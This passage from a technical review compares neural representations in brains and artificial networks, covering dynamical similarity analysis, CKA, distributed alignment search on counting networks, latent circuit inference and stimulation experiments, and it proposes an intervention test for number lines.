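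This is strong evidence for a shared geometry, but the rotations connect the encoders' outputs rather than the raw responses. The encoders selected what was stable across repetitions, which may have removed some of the stretching in the raw responses. More importantly, the study compared human brains with one another. People share a genetic plan for the visual system and years of similar visual experience, so the similarity between their brains does not show that an artificial network with a different history would develop the same geometry.

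The two views can be reconciled because the algebra shows which geometries are possible, whereas convergence concerns which ones learning and evolution tend to produce. Noise in the weights, limits on their size, rich learning and demanding tasks can all narrow the range of geometries produced. Comparing two-digit numbers is not demanding for a network, so the argument from difficulty gives little reason to think that people and networks must solve it in the same way.

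### Comparing dynamics directly

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues developed, compares the rules by which two systems change instead of the positions of their states. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, describe the steps:

1. Record the activity of each system over time.
2. Combine each state with several earlier states into one longer list. In this larger space, a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics much better.
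3. Reduce the lists to their r most important directions, scaled to equal size. Call the result v(t).
4. Find the matrix A that best predicts the next step, v(t+1) ≈ A v(t).
5. Rotate or reflect one system's matrix to fit the other's as closely as possible, and measure the remaining difference:

d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖, over all rotations and reflections C.

For the two networks that remember a location, A is the identity matrix in the first and a quarter turn in the second, even without adding earlier states. No rotation or reflection turns one matrix into the other, and d is 2. If two networks both rotated their memories by a quarter turn, d would be 0, whichever neurons they used.

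The scaling in the third step also handles the change of coordinates by G. With noiseless data and enough directions, replacing h by Gh only rotates v, so the distance between the original and rewritten networks is 0. But if G makes an important direction very small, the reduction to r directions may discard it.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, compared DSA with Procrustes analysis and centred kernel alignment (CKA). They generated pairs of signals with the same dynamics but different noise, then reduced the noise, which should hardly change a good measure's score. DSA scores shifted by 0.017, compared with 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA, which the researchers describe as a very slight advantage.

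The second test gave a clearer result. Recurrent networks learned a task made up of several simpler ones, after practising all, some or none of those simpler tasks. Earlier research suggested how closely each group's dynamics should resemble those of networks trained freely on the whole task. Only DSA put the groups in the expected order, and only its scores predicted how similarly the networks behaved. This supports using DSA to compare recurrent networks, although the test is valid only if the earlier research is right about how networks combine tasks.

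DSA was too slow for large collections of networks, partly because it had to restore C to an exact rotation or reflection after every step of the search. Behrad and colleagues introduced three faster search methods that handle this constraint with less computation. The methods also choose r automatically, by discarding directions no stronger than noise would produce. In one test, the researchers hid a system with three variables in 128 noisy channels, and the method correctly found three variables at moderate noise levels. The new scores stayed the same when the researchers deformed a network's ring of stable states, but changed when they gradually turned the ring into a line.

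The scores are still hard to interpret on their own. In the noise tests, DSA gave the values furthest from zero for signals with identical dynamics, so a nonzero distance does not necessarily mean that two systems differ. The scale also depends on how many earlier states the analysis includes. Huang and colleagues therefore kept these settings fixed within each task and compared their scores with a baseline from a single network.

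A more basic limit is that the fitted rule has no separate term for inputs. If an outside signal pushes activity along a path, A will partly describe the signal. DSA in this form could therefore be poorly suited to Pagan and colleagues' question of whether context changes the inputs to an area or the area's own dynamics. Because DSA compares only activity, it would also give Ger and Barak's two networks a distance of zero.

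### A partial match in working memory

Wan, Menendez and Postle (2022), in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, compared human EEG with recurrent networks on a task that requires holding two items in memory. Gratings appeared one after another at six possible angles, and the task was to say whether each matched the one before last. Each grating is irrelevant to the next comparison but needed for the one after, so the brain has to keep it without letting it interfere, and then make it available.

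The researchers analysed EEG from 42 people and the activity of ten LSTMs, each with 60 units, one for each electrode. LSTMs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what they store and forget. For each system, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace for the item while it was held for later use, another for when it was needed next, and a third for the decision.

| Comparison | Networks | EEG |
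| --- | --- | --- |
| Angle between waiting and needed items | 84° | 77° |
| Angle between waiting items and the decision | 81° | 82° |
| Angle between needed items and the decision | 35° | 83° |
| Code reverses when the item becomes needed | Yes | No |

The first two rows suggest a shared strategy of keeping a waiting item out of the way, but the other two suggest different mechanisms. In the networks, the code for an item changed smoothly until its sign reversed, and it then overlapped with the decision subspace, where it could affect the answer. The EEG code weakened along its original axes but never changed sign, and its subspace stayed almost at right angles to the decision subspace.

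The matching angles are also weaker evidence than they look. Wan and colleagues calculated each one from two pairs of axes, as

angle = arccos( |v₁·u₁| × |v₂·u₂| ),

where v₁ and v₂ are the axes of one subspace and u₁ and u₂ those of the other. Multiplying two cosines pushes the result towards 90°. If both pairs of axes were 60° apart, the formula would give 76°. Subspaces chosen at random in only five dimensions would average about 82°. Two systems could therefore both have angles of around 80° without sharing a strategy for protecting memories, and only a comparison with suitable random subspaces could rule this out.

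The missing reversal is just as hard to interpret, because EEG mixes signals from many areas. If one area contributed 70% of the code that reaches the scalp and kept its sign, while another contributed 30% and reversed completely, the combined code would fall from 1 to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 but stay positive. The EEG result also fits a brain in which no area reverses its code. An earlier analysis of the same recordings found a reversed code for waiting items, relative to a model trained on a simpler memory task, so whether a reversal appears may also depend on the analysis method.

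Whether a network matches the brain can also depend on its design. *Hierarchical Representational Transformations of Working Memory in Humans and Machines* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared fMRI data with several networks on a task in which people matched each photograph with the previous one. In people, the code changed a lot between storage and retrieval in early visual areas but was more stable in the prefrontal cortex. Networks showed a similar gradient if their visual part had learned from labelled images, but not if it had learned without labels. Gated recurrent parts, such as LSTMs, also matched the brain better than a simple recurrent network did. A match or mismatch with one network may therefore reflect that network's architecture and training more than the task.

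### When one strong feature dominates the score

Two systems can get a high similarity score because they share a single prominent feature. Suppose a brain and a network both represent eight objects, and both encode size along an axis where large and small objects lie at 3 and −3. The brain also encodes shape at 1 and −1, while the network encodes colour at 1 and −1. If the three features are independent across the objects, the linear CKA between the systems is 81/82, or about 0.99, but it would be 0 if neither system encoded size.

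Such imbalances can arise in training. Lampinen and colleagues showed that when networks learn an easy feature and a hard one equally well, the easy feature can still account for much more of the variation in their activity. CKA would then mostly compare the easy features. Two systems could compute the hard feature in completely different ways with hardly any effect on the score, even though that feature may be the one that requires the interesting computation. A related problem arises in Qian and Pehlevan's low-activity networks, where the directions with the most activity were not the ones that most influenced the answer.

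In the number task, context and the appearance of the digits are obvious candidates for dominant features, although Luyckx's regression separated both from magnitude. EEG also picks up some neural activity better than others, because a signal is strong at the scalp only if many neurons with suitable positions and orientations are active together. A small population could therefore perform the comparison while contributing little to the map.

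Even if the human and network number lines matched perfectly, several mechanisms could explain why they are centred. A context signal could subtract the middle of the range by shifting all the states along the magnitude axis. An earlier area could recentre the numbers before passing them on. Or the recurrent dynamics could pull activity towards a different resting point in each context. All three could produce the same parallel lines by 500 milliseconds, when the EEG map begins. To tell them apart, researchers would need to track the number code in separate brain areas as it forms, which scalp electrodes cannot do reliably.

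## Interventions that test whether the geometry is used

Tracking a number code from one brain area to the next could show where the brain recentres the code, but not whether any decision depends on it. A fitted readout shows only that the information is available. To show that the system uses it, an experimenter has to change the information and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

The most accurate decoder can rely on activity that has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a network's output depends only on its first unit, whose activity equals the magnitude plus noise with a variance of 4. A second unit also carries the magnitude, with independent noise of variance 1, but has no effect on the output. The most accurate linear decoder gives the first unit a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 0.8. Pushing activity one unit along the decoder's axis would change the output by only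 0.24, while the same push along the first unit's axis would change it by 1.

### Changing training, weights or activity

The cue, blocking and memory manipulations in the number-comparison network changed its training. They help show what produces a geometry, but retraining creates a new network that may differ from the old one in many ways, so if it generalises less well, the loss of parallel lines may not be the reason.

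Changing a trained network's weights is a more specific test. When Luyckx and colleagues shuffled their network's output weights, the network no longer benefited from having learned an earlier ordered series. But shuffling destroys everything those weights do, and almost any damage makes a network worse. A change that produces a specific, predicted error is much better evidence that the network uses the geometry. Shifting activity along a chosen axis can provide this evidence without changing the weights.

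### Swapping a count between two runs

In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) used such shifts to find out how networks count. Their networks received a series of 1 to 20 items and then a trigger symbol, after which they had to produce the same number of responses and stop. The training data had no labels for the quantities and left out 4, 9, 14 and 17. The researchers analysed networks that were more than 99% accurate, including on the four omitted quantities.

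A network could solve the task with a single count that goes up with each item and down with each response. It could also keep separate counts of items and responses and stop when they match. Distributed alignment search tests whether a network's activity contains a variable from one of these programs:

1. Run the network on two sequences, stop each partway, and call the hidden states h_source and h_target.
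2. Rotate both states with a matrix Q, replace some coordinates of the target with those of the source, and rotate back: h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_target + D Q h_source]. The matrix D has ones on its diagonal for the swapped coordinates and zeros elsewhere.
3. Let the network continue from h_new, and compare its outputs with what the program would produce after the same swap.
4. Adjust Q, but not the network, to make the outputs match more often. Then test Q on new pairs of sequences.

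For example, the source might have received three items, while the target has received one item, then the trigger, and has made one response. The target's count is now 0, so without the swap it should stop. If the swap transfers the source's count, the network should produce three more responses and then stop. The score is the percentage of swaps after which every output is correct.

The researchers tested two kinds of gated recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. In one version of the task, items and responses had different symbols, and in another they shared one symbol. The table gives scores for the single count and for the separate count of items, using either a rotation or a more flexible linear map:

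| Network and symbols | Single count, rotation | Item count, rotation | Single count, linear map | Item count, linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRU, different symbols | 95% | 48% | 99% | 92% |
| GRU, same symbol | 37% | 25% | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, different symbols | 99% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| LSTM, same symbol | 96% | 86% | 99% | 98% |

With different symbols, the rotation scores clearly support a single count. In a map of one GRU's activity, the state moved along a line as items arrived, jumped sideways at the trigger, and then moved back along a parallel line. The swaps suggest that the network used this arrangement. Because the researchers sampled both states from either phase of the task, about half the swaps should have moved a count from one phase to the other. Even if every failure was one of these cross-phase swaps, about 90% of the cross-phase swaps would have worked.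 This is causal evidence that the two contexts share a count code, but both used the same range of numbers, so the experiment does not test normalisation.

In a small LSTM, two of the 20 units followed the count closely, but swapping their activity transferred the count only 40% of the time, so correlation alone would have been misleading. Swapping activity along a single direction found with a linear map transferred the count 83% of the time. The codes were not perfectly discrete, since swaps in the GRUs failed more often when the counts were large or far apart.

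Transformers solved the task differently. Swapping a supposed running count worked only 11% to 13% of the time. In one type of transformer, Grant and colleagues replaced the whole state at the current position after the first layer, and the network still continued with its original answer 96% of the time. The transformers seemed to count each item as +1 and each response as −1, and to add up the whole sequence again at every step. Grant and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry a running state forward by at most one step per layer, so their two-layer networks could not have kept a count through a long sequence. Equally accurate networks can therefore differ in whether they store a count.

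### Why the class of mappings matters

The GRU that failed with a rotation had a different geometry. In a plot of its activity, the state jumped back at the trigger to the start of a parallel line, then moved in the same direction as before at a rate that depended on how many items it had seen. Yet a linear map recovered the single count almost perfectly.

A rotation can fail because it keeps the swapped variable at right angles to everything else. Suppose a network stores a count c and a phase p (0 for items, 1 for responses) as the state (c + p, p). In the earlier example, the source is (3, 0) and the target is (1, 1). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (3, 1), which represents a count of 2 instead of 3. No other rotation of the axes gives the correct state either. A linear map that subtracts the second coordinate from the first separates the count from the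 phase. Swapping the count and then reversing the map gives the correct state, (4, 1).

This flexibility makes a high score less informative. With linear maps, the separate item count also scored above 90%, because the single count is the difference between the two separate counts. But linear maps did not fit every program. A program that counted in steps of varying size reached only 72% in a GRU trained with different symbols and 89% in a GRU trained with the same symbol.

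The method becomes meaningless if there is no limit on the mapping. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some non-linear map will align any network with any algorithm. It also reported perfect alignment scores for language models with random weights, on a task those models could not do. Simpler maps were enough as training progressed. A successful swap is therefore convincing only if the map is simple and the same method fails for plausible alternatives.

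Swaps can also create states that a network would never reach on its own. If natural states fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states. These states are harmless if later layers ignore what is unnatural about them, but they can also produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason by activating pathways that are normally inactive. A penalty that kept altered states closer to natural ones reduced the problem without lowering accuracy.

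### Predicting the effect of a changed connection

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested predictions about connections. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units on the task from Mante and colleagues, in which either colour or motion is relevant. They then fitted a circuit of eight nodes to each network's activity and outputs, with two nodes each for context, colour, motion and choice:

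y = Qx, dx/dt = −x + f(w x + w_in u).

Here y is the network's activity, x the activity of the nodes and u the input. Each column of Q is the pattern of network activity that corresponds to one node, and w holds the connections between nodes.

In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. If the circuit is right, the network's connections W should satisfy QᵀWQ ≈ w. The two sides matched closely (correlation 0.89), although the fitting never used W. The equation also implies that strengthening the circuit's connection from node j to node i by δ corresponds to adding δ q_i q_jᵀ to W, where q_i and q_j are columns of Q.

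This led to two predictions about errors. Weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes should make colour influence choices when only motion matters. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice should reduce right-hand choices when colour matters. Both changes had the predicted effects in the full network.

They also directly compared the axis of a decoder trained to read motion with the circuit's own motion axis. The decoded motion signal was equally strong in both contexts, which suggested that the network did not suppress irrelevant motion. But pushing activity along the decoder's axis hardly affected choices, while an equally large push along the circuit's axis shifted them. As in the two-unit example, the decoder used information that was available but had little influence on the output.

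Langdon and Engel then fitted the circuit to the original recordings from two monkeys and again found suppression of the irrelevant feature. The fitted subspace contained only 11% of the variance in one monkey's activity and 7% in the other's. When they removed the connections between nodes, the fitted model had other axes with less suppression, so the recordings alone are not enough to establish which axes matter.

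The monkeys' brains could not be perturbed, so the test relied on their errors. When colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant feature was less suppressed on error trials than on correct ones. This supports the proposed circuit, but a monkey that misread the context cue would show the same pattern even if suppression were a by-product of some other mechanism.

### Stimulation and silencing in animals

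Aiming at a coding axis is much harder in a brain, because an electrode excites whichever cells are nearby. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, faced this problem with monkeys choosing between two juices, since the cells for the two juices are mixed together. They solved it by using the fact that these cells adapt to the range of values on offer. If a current raises firing by δr, the equivalent increase in value is

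δV = (δr/Δr) ΔV,

where Δr is the cells' range of firing rates and ΔV the range of values. Suppose one juice's value ranges over 10 units and the other's over 5. A current that adds a tenth of the firing range to both groups of cells would add 1 to the value of the first juice and 0.5 to the second. Stimulation should therefore favour the juice with the wider range, and it did so in both monkeys (correlations of 0.53 and 0.29 across sessions).

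Of the animal experiments, this one comes closest to testing rescaled magnitudes. Equal increases in firing did not cancel out, which supports the conclusion from earlier recordings that a later stage corrects for the rescaling. But the monkeys did not have to transfer a judgement from one range to another.

Silencing an area, as Wang and colleagues did in their timing experiment, is less specific. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (DeWind, Peng and colleagues, 2017), two monkeys judged which of two displays had more red dots or, in another task, which was redder. Silencing either of two parietal areas impaired both judgements to a similar degree. The areas therefore contribute to number judgements, but perhaps only through attention or a general comparison process.

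Experiments that silence value-related brain areas have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats, which corresponds to an area where human brain activity reflects value (*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). The rats' choices between goods did not change, although silencing did disrupt another task. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that silencing the lateral orbital area in mice made their choices erratic (*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*). Both results may be right, since the species and areas differed. A lack of effect is also hard to interpret because the brain can compensate for a silenced area, as *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports for monkeys.

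### Brain–computer interfaces

In a brain–computer interface, the experimenter's readout controls behaviour because a computer uses it to move a cursor. Researchers can change the readout to test which patterns of activity an animal can produce. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* describes an experiment in which Sadtler and colleagues did this with monkeys. The animals quickly learned new readouts that relied on the subspace their activity already occupied, but they learned readouts that required activity outside it much more slowly or not at all.

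*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2024) applied the same idea to trajectories, challenging monkeys to violate the natural time course of activity in their motor cortex, including by running it backwards. In a commentary, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) concludes that these time courses cannot change rapidly. The subspaces and trajectories found in motor cortex therefore constrain what it can do, at least in the short term. But the experiments do not show which readout the brain itself uses for a judgement.

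Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying magnitude in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*. They studied people who used a brain-machine interface to make cursor movements of different durations, but they did not test transfer between ranges. None of these experiments with animals or people shows whether a judgement learned for one range of magnitudes carries over to another because the neural codes are parallel.

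### An intervention for the number lines

A modeller could run the missing experiment on a network like the one Sheahan and colleagues trained to compare numbers. The best time to intervene is while the network is storing one number and waiting for the next:

1. In the low context (25 to 35), find the axis along which activity changes with the stored number. Use only states that followed the same answer, so that the axis does not simply separate "larger" from "smaller".
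2. On new trials in each context, push activity up this axis by the distance that corresponds to 2.5 numbers in the low context. Then show the next number.
3. In separate trials, take the position of a stored 30 on this axis in the low context and swap it into a run from the high context (30 to 40).

If the network uses the axis, the push should make it treat the stored number as 2.5 higher. It should then wrongly answer "smaller" when the next number is only 1 or 2 larger than the stored one, and make no new errors when the next number is smaller. The rival accounts make different predictions for the other contexts:

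| Account | Low context: gaps that cause errors | High context | Wide context (25 to 40) | Stored number after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared axis, recentred and rescaled | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 35 |
| Shared axis, recentred only | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 35 |
| Shared axis, absolute scale | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 30 |
| Separate axes at right angles | 1 and 2 | None | None | Unchanged |
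| Parallel lines that do not affect answers | None | None | None | Unchanged |

The wide context tests rescaling. If its line is as long as the others, the push moves the stored number by 3.75, a quarter of that context's range of 15. The swap tests recentring, which the push cannot test because it moves every stored number by the same distance wherever the line is centred. If the modeller shows 33 after the swap, a network with recentred lines should answer "smaller", because its stored number now corresponds to 35, while one with an absolute scale should answer "larger".

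The push must not take activity beyond the ends of the number line, where the network's activity has never been. Equally large pushes in other directions in which its activity naturally varies should not cause the same errors. The modeller also has to confirm that the effect of the push lasts until the next number appears. Hawes and Nolan's network corrected an error in its position code within one time step, and a similar correction here could make the code look irrelevant even though the network uses it.

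Even if the predictions for a shared axis are correct, they won't show that the network can generalise, because it will have had feedback in every context. To test generalisation, the modeller could teach the network a new judgement, such as whether the stored number is above the middle of its range, with feedback only in the low context. The modeller could then rotate the high-context line away from the low-context axis by different angles and test the judgement in the high context. With the noise level used earlier for left–right readouts, accuracy should fall from 99% for parallel lines to 89% at 60° and 50% at 90°. If accuracy stayed high at every angle, the transfer would not depend on the lines being parallel.

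The experiment could be adapted for monkeys using the approach of Ballesta and colleagues. The monkeys would compare numbers in a narrow and a wide range while a weak current stimulated cells that fire more for larger numbers. If the brain rescales its number line to fit the range, the same current should shift judgements by a larger numerical amount in the wide range. DeWind and colleagues mention parietal cells whose firing changes steadily with number, and these would be a natural target. But if about half the cells in an area preferred small numbers and half preferred large ones, the effects would tend to cancel out, and the experimenters would have to stimulate selected cells individually.
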